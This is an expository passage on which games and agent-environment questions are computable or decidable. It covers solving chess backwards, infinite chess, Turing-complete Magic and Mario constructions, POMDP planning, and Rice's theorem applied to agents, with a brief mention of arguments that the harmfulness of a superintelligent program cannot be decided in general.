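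An interaction can go on forever in a world with finitely many states. The solitaire chess world has no last cycle, but a table that gives the percept and next state for every combination of state and action would emulate it for histories of any length. Chess would therefore be computable even without rules that force a game to end.

Official chess has such rules. A game ends in a draw if the same position occurs five times, or if each player makes 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Captures eventually run out and pawns never move backward, so no game can last forever. *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (2026) proves that the limit is 17,697 plies, where a ply is a move by one player. The proof divides a game into at most 118 segments of at most 150 plies each, which would allow 17,700, and then shows that a game with all 118 segments must fall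 at least three plies short of that total. The bound is exact because a known legal game, ending in checkmate, has that length.

### Solving a game backwards

Finiteness also makes it possible to compute perfect play. Suppose that two players take turns, both can see the whole position, chance plays no part, and there are finitely many positions, where a position includes whose turn it is. A program can solve the game by starting from its final positions:

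1. Mark every final position in which the player to move has lost as a loss.
2. Mark a position as a win if at least one move from it leads to a loss for the opponent.
3. Mark an unfinished position as a loss if every move from it leads to a win for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new position receives a mark. The remaining positions are draws.

(If a game has final positions in which the player to move has won, we mark those as wins at the start.)

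In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are five positions, with 0 to 4 counters left. A player who faces an empty pile has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. With 1 or 2 left, the player to move can take them all and win. With 3 left, both moves give the opponent a winning position, so the player to move loses. With 4 left, the player to move can take one and leave 3, so the first player wins.

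The result changes if a player who faces 3 counters may also pass, and an endless game counts as a draw. Passing leaves the opponent facing 3 counters, a position with no mark yet, so step 3 no longer marks it as a loss. No move from it wins either, so it stays unmarked. The position with 4 counters also stays unmarked, because it no longer has a winning move.

| Counters left | Original game, for the player to move | With passing allowed at 3 |
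|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loss | Loss |
| 1 | Win | Win |
| 2 | Win | Win |
| 3 | Loss | Draw |
| 4 | Win | Draw |

The method always finishes, because each round marks at least one new position or is the last. The positions left unmarked are draws. No move from an unmarked position leads to a loss for the opponent, because step 2 would then have marked the position as a win. If the game isn't over, at least one move leads to another unmarked position, because otherwise step 3 would have marked the position as a loss. Both players can therefore keep moving to unmarked positions, so neither can force a win.

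*The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) states that in any finite two-player game with perfect information, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Chess is such a game, but nobody has determined whether White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Writers often credit the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with analysing chess backwards in 1912, but MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* rejects this and dates the method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1953.

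A perfect chess player can ignore repetitions and the count of moves without a capture, even though both can end the game. Hamkins (2025), in *Tactics versus strategies*, reports that winning and drawing tactics for chess, which choose each move from the current position, need no information about threefold repetition or the fifty-move rule.

Emulating chess is much easier than solving it. An emulator has to apply the rules and produce the chosen opponent's replies, as any chess app does. It has to solve the game only if that opponent plays perfectly. A perfect opponent is also computable, because the backward method gives its moves, but no existing computer could run the method on the whole game. The method also doesn't apply directly to infinite boards or to games in which the players can't see the whole state.

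### The size of chess

*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) estimates that there are 4.82 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, with a margin of about 0.03 × 10⁴⁴ at 95% confidence. Tromp drew two million positions at random from a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ candidates that includes every legal position. With help from others, Tromp determined whether each one was legal, either by finding a game that reaches it or by proving that no game does. About 5.5% were legal.

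Some published figures are much smaller because they leave out pawn promotion. Gourion, for example, proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal diagrams without promotion, improving on an earlier bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰.

Chess programmers have used the backward method to solve positions with few pieces and store the results in endgame tables. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* includes a position that takes 243 moves to win. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, and a promotion leads to one with fewer pawns, so programmers begin with the smallest sets of pieces and, within each size, with positions that have no pawns.

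revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced the first free tables for seven pieces, counting the two kings. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, according to Lichess' *Op1*, which introduces a partial set of eight-piece tables. This set covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless there is a capture first, so programmers could solve these positions without solving most of the other eight-piece endings. The tables take up 63 tebibytes, enough that the collaborators sent them across the Atlantic on three hard drives. They hold only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games.

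Lichess describes a full eight-piece set as "not on the horizon". In May 2026 the programmer behind the seven-piece tables, who posts on a chess forum as syzygy, released a program that can in principle produce the whole set on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). The first two of the 2,520 tables are done. One of them, for four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes, but the largest tables without pawns would take about 12 days each and those with one pawn about a month. The complete set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and syzygy doesn't expect it before the end of 2030.

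Even that set would contain only about one legal chess position in 10²⁸. At the same rate of compression, tables for the whole game would need about 2 × 10²⁸ petabytes. The backward method is a correct program for solving chess and would finish after finitely many steps, but nobody can carry it out.

The repeated-state argument has the same weakness. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In principle, we can decide whether such a device halts by running it for that many steps, but no one could do this in practice.

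### Larger boards

Ordinary chess has a board of fixed size, so a finite table could in principle contain every answer. To study how the difficulty grows, we need chess on boards of every size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved the result stated in the title of their paper, *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*. As *Playing Games with Algorithms* explains, each side in their version still has one king, but the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board, and play can start from any arrangement of the pieces. The problem is to determine who can force checkmate.

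This problem is decidable because every board has finitely many positions, so the backward method always works. But the number of positions grows exponentially, and so does the time the method takes. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed that no method can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of n.

*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines their proof, which translates a game about the truth values in a logical formula into chess. The formula game is already known to require exponential time. For each instance of it, the proof constructs a chess position in which white queens can leave certain areas of the board by exits that correspond to the values of the variables. If the formula has the right value, a queen can reach the black king and give checkmate. White has a forced win exactly when the first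 player has one in the formula game, so a fast method for chess would also solve the formula game quickly.

The result depends on details of the rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the fifty-move rule, so a win could take exponentially many moves. With the rule in place, the length of a game is at most a fixed power of n, so a program can search the game using a polynomial amount of memory.

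Even a simple-looking game can be this hard. In Linear Chess, two armies fill a single line of cells, and only the two pieces at the border between them fight. The winning side replaces the losing piece with one of its own, chosen from a table of permitted replacements. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) shows that solving this game also takes exponential time, by translating an artificial "Halting Game" into it. So halting can make a finite game hard too, but the solution can still be computed given enough time.

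### Emulating part of a world

Dobrev doesn't regard the lack of an emulator as a serious problem, because the goal is a program that understands its world well enough to plan. Dobrev calls a full emulation "welcome though not mandatory". This view follows from the earlier *Before we can find a model, we must forget about perfection* (2019), which argues that an agent should look for many simple models instead of one perfect one, with each model describing a small part of the world, such as whether it is day or night.

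Chess programs already work with partial emulations. The traditional method, Min-Max, looks a limited number of moves ahead and assumes that each side will choose its best option. It has to stop early because the number of possible positions grows quickly. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) counts 20 positions after White's first move and 400 after Black's reply. Similarly, an agent in a world with an endless tape can't know everything on the tape, but it can record a finite section.

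Dobrev proposes that the agent use semidecidable rules in only one direction. For example, people apply the rule that a statement is true if it has a proof only when they have found a proof. Similarly, if a move is illegal whenever some algorithm can be executed, an agent that finds an execution can rule the move out.

This works for an agent because it can often proceed without knowing whether an execution exists. If it has searched for a million steps without finding one, it can choose a different move, keep searching, or try the move and see what happens. An emulator has none of these options because it must return a percept in every cycle, even when the right percept depends on there being no execution.

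With enough time, Min-Max would reach the end of every line of play in chess, and the partial emulation would become complete. In the world with the tape, extra time spent searching for an execution helps only if one exists. Dobrev slightly overstates the case when he writes that we "cannot ascertain" that a proof doesn't exist. Sometimes we can, just as the bbchallenge collaboration proved that millions of five-state machines never halt, but no single method can do this in every case.

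## Which changes to a game make its outcome undecidable?

A program can solve chess in principle because the game has finitely many positions and both players see the whole board. If a game lacks either feature, there may be no program that determines who wins, even when a program can easily run the game move by move.

### A board without edges

Infinite chess uses the ordinary pieces on a board that goes on forever in all four directions, so every square has a pair of whole-number coordinates. A game can start from any position. Pawns never promote, because there is no last row. A game that never ends is a draw.

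The mate-in-n problem is to determine whether a player can force checkmate within n moves from a given position with finitely many pieces. On an ordinary board, a program can try every line of play. On an infinite board, a queen on an open line has infinitely many moves, so a program can't finish checking even one move ahead this way. Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht (2012), in *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable*, prove that a single program still solves the problem for every such position and every n. This holds even though the statement to be checked ("White has a move such that, for every reply, White has a move...") has up to 2n alternating unbounded quantifiers, which normally suggests a problem high in the arithmetical hierarchy.

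Their proof depends on two properties of chess. First, no new pieces enter the game, so a fixed-length list of coordinates can describe every position. Second, we can state the rules of movement using only addition. For example, the squares (x₀, y₀) and (x₁, y₁) lie on the same diagonal exactly when x₀ + y₀ = x₁ + y₁ or x₀ + y₁ = x₁ + y₀. We can therefore write "White can force mate in n moves" as a statement of Presburger arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. A program can decide every statement of this theory. If we add multiplication, no program can decide them all, because the statements can then describe how any program runs.

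A program checking for mate in one has to consider only finitely many kinds of move, because a rook that gives checkmate from very far away also does so from every greater distance along the same line.

Infinite chess still differs from chess on a very large board. Two rooks that protect each other can checkmate a lone king on any large finite board, but not on an infinite one.

### Winning without a deadline

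A program can look for a forced mate in one move, then in two, then in three, and so on. If White can force mate within some fixed number of moves, the program will eventually find the mate. But *Transfinite Game Values in Infinite Chess* (Evans and Hamkins, 2013) shows that White can also have a forced win with no such limit. In one position, Black's best first move is to send a rook as far up the board as Black likes. White then drives the black king up the board with checks until it reaches its own rook and is checkmated. White always wins after finitely many moves, but Black's first move determines how many, so the position isn't mate-in-n for any n.

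Evans and Hamkins measure the distance to victory with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The position with the rook has value ω, the first infinite ordinal. In a position with value ω·2, Black can twice choose a delay of any length. In a position with value ω², Black first chooses how many such delays there will be.

Brumleve and colleagues left open whether a program can determine, for every position with finitely many pieces, whether White can force a win. They conjectured that no program can, and that the problem lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

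### A draw that no program can hold

Evans and Hamkins construct a position with infinitely many pieces. Black can draw from this position, but always loses if a deterministic program chooses Black's moves and White plays correctly. The position is computable, meaning a program can report what stands on any given square.

The construction starts from a tree whose paths are strings of 0s and 1s. By König's lemma, an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each fork has an infinite path. But even if a program can check which strings belong to the tree, there may be no program that follows an infinite path.

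One such tree contains a string of length k unless, for some i up to k, program i halts within k steps on input i and outputs the string's ith digit.

1. The tree is computable. To check a string of length k, we run k programs for k steps each.
2. The tree is infinite. We can make a string of any length by choosing each digit to differ from the corresponding program's output, if it has one.
3. No program computes an infinite path. If program e returned the ith digit of such a path for every i, then on input e it would return the path's own eth digit. Once program e had finished, the path would no longer be in the tree.

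Suppose program 1 outputs 0 after 3 steps and program 3 outputs 1 after 50 steps. Then strings that begin with 0 can have at most 2 digits, and strings with a 1 in third place can have at most 49. A climber who picks 1 at the third fork might therefore not reach a dead end until 46 digits later. If program 3 had never halted, the same choice would have been safe.

On the chessboard, the tree is a network of narrow channels between walls of bishops and rooks that cannot move. At first only the kings can move. The black king enters the tree, and the white king follows close behind and prevents it from turning back. Chess players can't pass, so the black king has to keep climbing. If it reaches a dead end, White checkmates it with a pawn.

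If Black follows an infinite path, the game never ends and is a draw. A deterministic program for Black can't follow such a path, so it eventually enters a dead end. White needs only a very simple program that follows the black king and checkmates it when possible. For Black, the board and White together form a computable environment in which every computable policy loses and some noncomputable policies survive forever.

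Tossing a coin at each fork doesn't help in this tree, because the king then survives forever with probability zero. Infinitely many of the programs output a 0 or a 1 only after the king has passed their fork, and at each of those forks the coin has a one-in-two chance of picking the wrong branch.

Evans and Hamkins also combine two trees in one position, so that each player tries to force the other up a tree. If the players may use any strategy, this position is a draw. But every computable strategy for either player loses to some computable strategy for the opponent. So if both players must use computable strategies, neither can force a win or even a draw, whereas in a finite game either one player can force a win or both can force a draw.

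### Chess as a universal game

*Universality of Infinite Chess* (Bolan and Tsevas, 2026) shows that infinite chess with infinitely many pieces can reproduce every game in a very general class called open games with draws. In these games, two players take turns naming whole numbers. Each player has a set of winning sequences and wins once the numbers named so far form one of them. If neither player ever wins, the game is a draw. For each such game, Bolan and Tsevas construct a chess position in which White can force a win exactly when the first player can, and Black can exactly when the second player can. A program can also convert a winning or drawing strategy for the number game into one for the chess position, and vice versa.

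In this position, each player controls one free bishop at a time, and the two bishops chase each other through a tree. A player names a number by choosing which of the infinitely many squares along an empty diagonal to stop on. The opponent then has to follow and capture, and makes the next choice. A player who reaches a square with no onward diagonal loses, because the other player's bishop can escape from the tree and checkmate the trapped king. The main obstacle on a flat board was getting the branches of the tree to cross, which empty diagonals can do freely.

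The outcome of infinite chess with infinitely many pieces is therefore undecidable. For any program p, there is a game in which the players name numbers and the first player wins at move t if p has halted within t steps, whatever numbers were named. The second player never wins. The first player can force a win exactly when p halts, and a program can produce the corresponding chess position from p. A program that could determine the outcome of every such position would solve the halting problem.

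Winning strategies can be far harder to compute than answers to halting questions. The hyperarithmetic sets extend the arithmetical hierarchy beyond all its finite levels, using ordinals that a program can describe. Evans and Hamkins showed that a player who can force a win from a computable position always has a hyperarithmetic strategy. Bolan and Tsevas show that simpler strategies are not always enough, because for every hyperarithmetic set there is a computable position in which any winning strategy can be used to compute that set.

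Holding a draw can require an even more complex strategy. Bolan and Tsevas construct a computable position in which a program playing White defeats every hyperarithmetic strategy for Black, although Black can draw with a non-hyperarithmetic one.

The same construction settles how long a forced win can take. The previous record was ω⁴, and Bolan and Tsevas show that every countable ordinal is the value of some position, even when the only pieces are pawns and the two kings. The question about positions with finitely many pieces remains open, because all of these constructions need infinitely many.

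Infinitely many pieces can also make the game impossible for a program to run. Suppose the black king is on an otherwise empty row, with a black knight on every square of the row above. Column n has a white rook t squares above the knight if program n halts at step t, and no rook if it never halts. The white king is far below. A program can report what is on any square, so the position is computable. Players may not expose their own king to capture, so when the black king is in column n, the knight above it may move only if program n never halts. An emulator that could always tell whether a move is legal would therefore solve the halting problem, as in the halting quiz. This can't happen with finitely many pieces, because a program can check each of them in turn.

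### Cards that copy a Turing machine

The proof for mate-in-n relied on no new pieces entering the game. In the trading card game *Magic: The Gathering*, by contrast, cards can create any number of creatures, represented by tokens, and can make them stronger or weaker without limit. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) uses this to build a universal Turing machine with 2 states and 18 symbols. Once the machine starts, the two players, Alice and Bob, have no choices left. Alice wins if the machine halts. Otherwise the forced moves repeat without end, which the rules treat as a draw. No program can determine the outcome of every such game.

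A row of creature tokens serves as the tape. Every creature has a power and a toughness, written as a pair such as 3/3, and dies if its toughness falls to 0. A 2/2 token represents the cell under the machine's head. Green tokens of 3/3, 4/4 and so on represent the cells to its left, and white ones represent the cells to its right. Each token's creature type represents the symbol in its cell.

Suppose the head reads symbol 1, represented by an Aetherborn, and the machine's rule is to write symbol 18 and move left.

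1. Alice has to play a card that gives every creature −2/−2 for the turn. The 2/2 Aetherborn dies, and the other tape tokens survive.
2. A card already on the table responds to the death of an Aetherborn by creating a white 2/2 Sliver, which represents symbol 18.
3. Alice has to play a card whose effect is to give all white creatures +2/+2, followed by one that gives every creature −1/−1. The Sliver becomes 3/3 and now represents the cell just to the right of the head. The green 3/3 becomes 2/2, so the head has moved left.

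Tokens at either end of the tape create a new blank cell whenever the head reaches them. When the machine halts, it creates a blue creature, which gives Alice the last colour she needs for a card that wins the game.

Churchill and colleagues list a tournament-legal 60-card deck that can set all this up on the first turn, given the right draw. But the proof assumes that players must state numbers in binary, because a player could otherwise name a number by a description that no program can evaluate. It also assumes unlimited time and space, which tournaments don't provide.

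A program can run this position step by step, because it only has to follow a Turing machine. Churchill and colleagues conjecture that a program can compute the next state of any game of Magic after a legal move, but the only way they know to prove it is to check more than 20,000 cards.

Biderman (2020) adds choices to the construction. Alice and Bob take turns choosing numbers for n rounds, and the Turing machine then starts with those numbers on its tape. If "mate" includes any state from which the first player is certain to win and nobody has a choice left, the mate-in-n problem for Magic reaches higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy as n grows. The general question of whether a player has a winning strategy lies outside the hierarchy. Mate-in-n in infinite chess has the same alternating quantifiers but is decidable, because the condition after the quantifiers needs only addition,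 whereas in Magic that condition can describe any computation.

### Counting with Goombas

*You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for several *Super Mario* games, in which a single player guides Mario past enemies to a goal. The proofs use counter machines, which store whole numbers in counters and have instructions to add 1, subtract 1, jump to another instruction if a counter is 0, and halt. A counter machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine.

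In a Mario level, the number of Goombas (a type of enemy) on a platform can serve as a counter. Mario changes or tests the number by passing through tunnels. In the *Super Mario Maker* version, the tunnel for subtraction ends in a row of spikes that is too wide to jump. On the way, Mario has to hit a block that knocks a Goomba off the platform and onto the spikes. He can then bounce off the Goomba to reach the other side. If the platform is empty, he can't get across. The tunnel that tests for 0 leads up through the platform, where any Goomba would kill him.

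Demaine and colleagues connect such tunnels to turn any counter machine into a level that Mario can complete if and only if the machine halts. The problem is semidecidable, because a program can try every sequence of button presses and will eventually complete any solvable level. For *New Super Mario Bros. Wii*, they fit a universal counter machine on one screen.

This result requires removing the game's timer and its limit on enemies. In the real game, a pipe stops producing Goombas when there are eight on the screen. With these limits in place, the level has finitely many states, so a program could use the repeated-state argument that works for chess to decide whether Mario can reach the goal. The rules of Magic don't limit the number of tokens, so Churchill and colleagues can say that their result applies to the game as people play it.

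### A finite world with a hidden state

Planning can be undecidable even with finitely many states if the agent can't see which state it is in. The standard model of this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP as having finite sets of states, actions and observations. For each state r and action a, there is a probability T(o, q | r, a) that the agent receives observation o and the state becomes q. The agent sees only its actions and the observations.

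The agent can summarise everything it knows about the present state in a belief, which gives each state a probability. If the belief is b, and the agent takes action a and observes o, its new belief in state q is

b′(q) = Σᵣ b(r) T(o, q | r, a) / Σₛ Σᵣ b(r) T(o, s | r, a).

The numerator is the probability that the agent observes o and the state becomes q, and the denominator is the probability of observing o. If all the probabilities are rational numbers, a program can calculate the beliefs exactly, as well as the probability of the next observation after any history. Every such POMDP is therefore a computable environment.

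But even a very small POMDP can produce infinitely many beliefs. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four states, which we can call "not ready", "ready", "success" and "failure". The agent can wait or commit, and its observations give it no information about the state. Waiting moves the state from "not ready" to "ready" with a fixed probability, say 1/2. Committing leads to success if the state is "ready" and to failure if it is "not ready".

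After n waits, the probability that the state is still "not ready" is 1/2ⁿ, so the belief never repeats. An agent that waits ten times before committing succeeds with probability 1023/1024, and one that waits longer does better, but no policy succeeds with certainty. The repeated-state argument would have to apply to beliefs, and it fails because there are infinitely many of them.

### Storing a string in a probability

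A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters. After each letter it moves at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the letter. No program can determine, for every such automaton, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) apply this result to planning in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. A probabilistic automaton is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose observations carry no information, with letters as actions and strings as plans. If we add a "stop" action that leads to a target from accepting states and to failure from all others, the probability of reaching the target by following a plan and then stopping equals the probability that the automaton accepts the string.

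The problem is so hard because the probabilities of just two states can encode a string of any length. Suppose the states are "low" and "high", and x is the probability of "high". When the process reads a binary digit d, it leaves the state alone with probability 1/2 and otherwise sets it to "high" if d is 1 and "low" if d is 0, so x becomes (x + d)/2. If x starts at 1/2, reading 1, 0, 1 changes it to 3/4, 3/8 and 11/16. In binary these are 0.11, 0.011 and 0.1011, so x contains all the digits in reverse order, followed by a final 1. Every string therefore gives a different x, however long the string is.

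We can now build a planning problem out of the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about dominoes that each have one string on the top half and another on the bottom. Using as many copies of each domino as we like, we have to find a row of one or more dominoes whose top and bottom halves spell the same string. For example, if domino A has 1 above 10 and domino B has 01 above 1, the row AB spells 101 on both halves. No program can determine, for every set of dominoes, whether it has a solution, because we can design the dominoes so that any matching row has to spell out a halting run of a chosen Turing machine.

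1. The agent's actions are to place a domino or to stop. It receives no useful observations.
2. A hidden coin toss at the start determines whether the process reads the top strings or the bottom strings. Let x be the probability of "high" if it reads the top and y the probability if it reads the bottom.
3. The process passes if it reads the top and ends "high", or reads the bottom and ends "low". The probability of passing is q = (x + 1 − y)/2, which is exactly 1/2 when the two strings match and some other number when they don't.
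4. Run two independent copies of this process on the same dominoes. When the agent stops, it reaches the target if the first copy passes and the second doesn't. This has probability q(1 − q), which is 1/4 if q is 1/2 and less otherwise.

The agent can therefore reach the target with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the dominoes have a solution. In the example, the row AB gives x = y = 11/16, so the agent reaches the target with probability 1/4. Domino A alone gives x = 3/4 and y = 3/8, so the probability is 55/256, or about 0.215. Choosing dominoes at random doesn't help, because it only averages the results of different rows.

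Each copy has four hidden states, so two copies have 16 combinations. Adding a starting state, a target state and a failure state brings the whole process to only 19 states. Stopping in the starting state leads to failure.

This version depends on distinguishing 1/4 from numbers just below it, but no program can always find the best probability even approximately. As Fijalkow and colleagues explain, a 1989 result by Condon and Lipton implies that no program can always distinguish processes in which the best probability is above 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3. A program can calculate the best probability of reaching the target within one step, two steps, three steps and so on. These numbers rise towards the true value, but no program can always determine how far below it they are.

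The problem is easier when later rewards count for less. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and its weight falls by 10% with every step. All the rewards after the first hundred steps together add less than 0.0003 to the total, so a program can ignore them and still approximate the best total closely. But Madani, Hanks and Condon prove that even then, no program can always determine whether some policy's total reaches a given threshold. An approximation can't settle the question when the best total equals the threshold or is extremely close to it.

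### When planning is decidable again

Some questions about POMDPs can be answered from a list of the currently possible states, without their probabilities. A process with N states has at most 2ᴺ − 1 such lists, so the repeated-state argument works again, and a program can decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1. In the example with waiting, the list never changes after the first wait, so we can't tell from it that the chance of success approaches 1.

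Hidden states are less of a problem if the agent sometimes learns which state it is in. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) defines a POMDP as strongly revealing if every possible move from one state to another has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. If we add such signals to the example, the agent can wait until one identifies the state as "ready" and then commit, which succeeds with probability 1.

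Belly and colleagues prove that, for strongly revealing POMDPs, a program can decide whether the agent can achieve a goal with probability 1, even for complicated goals about what happens infinitely often. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can also approximate the highest achievable probability of success to any desired accuracy in exponential time. It also shows that if an agent can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1 in such a POMDP, some policy reaches exactly 1.

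| Question about reaching a target | POMDPs in general | Strongly revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy succeed with probability 1? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| What is the best probability, to a chosen precision? | Not computable | Computable |

Belly and colleagues prove that some goals remain undecidable even in POMDPs where, under every policy, the agent learns the state infinitely often with probability 1. They call these POMDPs weakly revealing. In their example, the agent keeps returning to a known state but has to take a risk in each round between visits. It can wait until its chance of failure in round n is 1/2ⁿ. These chances add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 it fails only finitely often. But this requires longer and longer waits, which no policy with finite memory can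 produce. The exact probabilities between visits therefore still matter.

Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) find another decidable class, which doesn't need the state to be revealed. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. The tiger stays put while the agent listens, but the sounds are unreliable, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the number of states the agent considers possible never grows, and a program can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target to any precision. The example with waiting is outside the class because the state may change during a wait and the observation doesn't reveal whether it did.

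We can also restrict the agent instead of the world. Asadi and colleagues showed in 2024 that if we fix the size of the agent's memory in advance, a program can decide whether policies of that size get arbitrarily close to certain success. In the waiting example, an agent with no memory can commit with probability 1% at each step, which succeeds about 98% of the time, and a smaller probability does better. But if we require only that the memory be finite, without setting a specific limit, the problem is undecidable again.

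If the agent has a fixed number of steps, planning is always decidable, because there are finitely many histories to consider. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves that planning is PSPACE-hard even for revealing POMDPs, where the agent sees the state now and then, so it is as hard as for POMDPs in general. If the agent sees the state at every step, a program can find the best policy in polynomial time.

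## If a pair can be run, can its future behaviour be decided?

Even when a program can easily emulate a pair, it may be impossible to decide what the pair will eventually do, as in some games of *Magic: The Gathering* where every move is forced. What can be decided depends on the question and on whether the programs have limited memory or running time.

### The button

Suppose an agent has two actions, "wait" and "press", and the environment sends 0 in every cycle. For any program p that takes no input, let A(p) be the agent that runs one more step of p in each cycle, presses in the cycle when p halts, and otherwise waits. A(p) always acts, so a program can emulate the pair. But no program can decide, for every p, whether A(p) will ever press. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because we can construct A(p)'s code from p's, and A(p) presses if and only if p halts.

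For example, if p is the five-state Busy Beaver winner, A(p) waits for 47,176,869 cycles and then presses. Someone who watched the first 47 million cycles would see only waiting, exactly as if p ran forever.

The best-known published version of this argument, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016), considers a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on data D will harm humans. No program can compute this function, because R might run an arbitrary Turing machine and harm humans only if that machine halts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the example of a program that tries to solve a puzzle and then opens a safe.

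Like the halting quiz, this argument needs infinitely many questions, each about a different agent. The answer for a single agent can still be hard to find. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test anyone could run, but certifying that it never opens the safe would require proving the conjecture.

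One can also ask infinitely many questions about a single pair. Suppose an agent runs all programs side by side and, whenever one halts, outputs that program's number as a sequence of actions. Another program can emulate this agent for any number of cycles, but no program can decide, for every n, whether the agent will ever output n.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that the same difficulty affects every property that concerns a program's behaviour, except those that all programs have or all programs lack. A property concerns a program's behaviour if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. (The function is undefined on any input that makes the program run forever.) "Returns 0 on every input" is such a property. "Contains fewer than 100 instructions" isn't, because we can lengthen a program without changing what it computes.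 Nor is "Halts within 100 steps on input 5", because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function.

A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of behaviour. Bédard proves it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program D decides such a property. Let L be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that L lacks the property. (If L has it, swap "has" and "lacks" below.)
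2. Some program K has the property, because it is non-trivial.
3. For any program p that takes no input, write a program that first runs p and then, if p halts, runs K on whatever input it received.
4. If p halts, the new program computes the same function as K, so it has the property. If p runs forever, the new program never answers, just like L, so it lacks the property.
5. D's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether p halts, which is impossible.

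For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it adds 1 to its input.

### Agents that always act

Rice's theorem covers programs that may never answer, so we have to adapt it for agents that act in every cycle. The program in step 3 might run p forever and never take its first action. Some non-trivial properties of agents that always act are decidable. For example, we can find out whether such an agent presses the button in cycle 1 by running it for one cycle.

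We can adapt the proof by having an agent run p in the background while it acts, as the button agent does. Suppose that agent A's history in a computable, deterministic environment has some property. Suppose also that a program, given any t, can produce an agent Bₜ that acts exactly like A for the first t cycles but whose history lacks the property. We can then build an agent that copies A while running one step of p per cycle, and switches to Bₜ if p halts at step t. Its history has the property exactly when p never halts, so the property is undecidable.

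For "never presses the button", A can wait forever, and Bₜ can wait for t cycles and then press. For "presses in cycle 1", there is no suitable Bₜ, because the answer is fixed after one cycle.

The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem, from the late 1950s, shows that if a program decides a property of policies for all agents that always act, then its answer for each agent is determined by that agent's actions after a finite list of histories. Any other such agent that takes the same actions after those histories gets the same answer.

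### Ever, never and infinitely often

Some undecidable questions are easier than others. "The agent will press the button at some point" is semidecidable, because a single press confirms it, but no amount of waiting refutes it. A single press refutes "the agent will never press the button", but no finite history confirms it.

"The agent will press the button infinitely often" is harder. However many times the agent has pressed, it may now stop forever, and however long it has waited, it may start again. Reading the agent's code doesn't help in general, as two agents show:

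- One presses in every cycle until p halts, then waits forever. It presses infinitely often exactly when p never halts, so a program that could confirm "infinitely often" could also confirm that p never halts.
- Another waits until p halts, then presses in every cycle. It presses only finitely often exactly when p never halts, so no program can confirm "only finitely often" in every case.

A program that revises its answers can eventually get "ever" and "never" right by assuming that the agent will never press the button, then changing its answer if the agent does. But this doesn't work for "infinitely often". Suppose an agent runs a program q on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and presses the button each time q finishes. It presses infinitely often exactly when q halts on every input, and we saw with the harder version of the halting quiz that no revising program eventually gets this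 right for every q.

| Claim about the agent | Can a program always confirm it when true? | Can a program always refute it when false? | Can a revising program eventually get it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses within 1,000 cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presses at some point | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never presses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Presses infinitely often | No | No | No |
| Presses only finitely often | No | No | No |

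### What a finite record can settle

The Rice–Shapiro theorem, a generalisation of Rice's theorem, explains why "ever" and "never" differ. Suppose one program can confirm that another program's behaviour has some property whenever it does, and only then. The theorem states that a function then has the property exactly when some finite part of it does, where a finite part gives the function's values on finitely many inputs and is undefined elsewhere. Roughly, the only general way to learn what a program does is to run it, and we have seen only finitely many results when we confirm anything.

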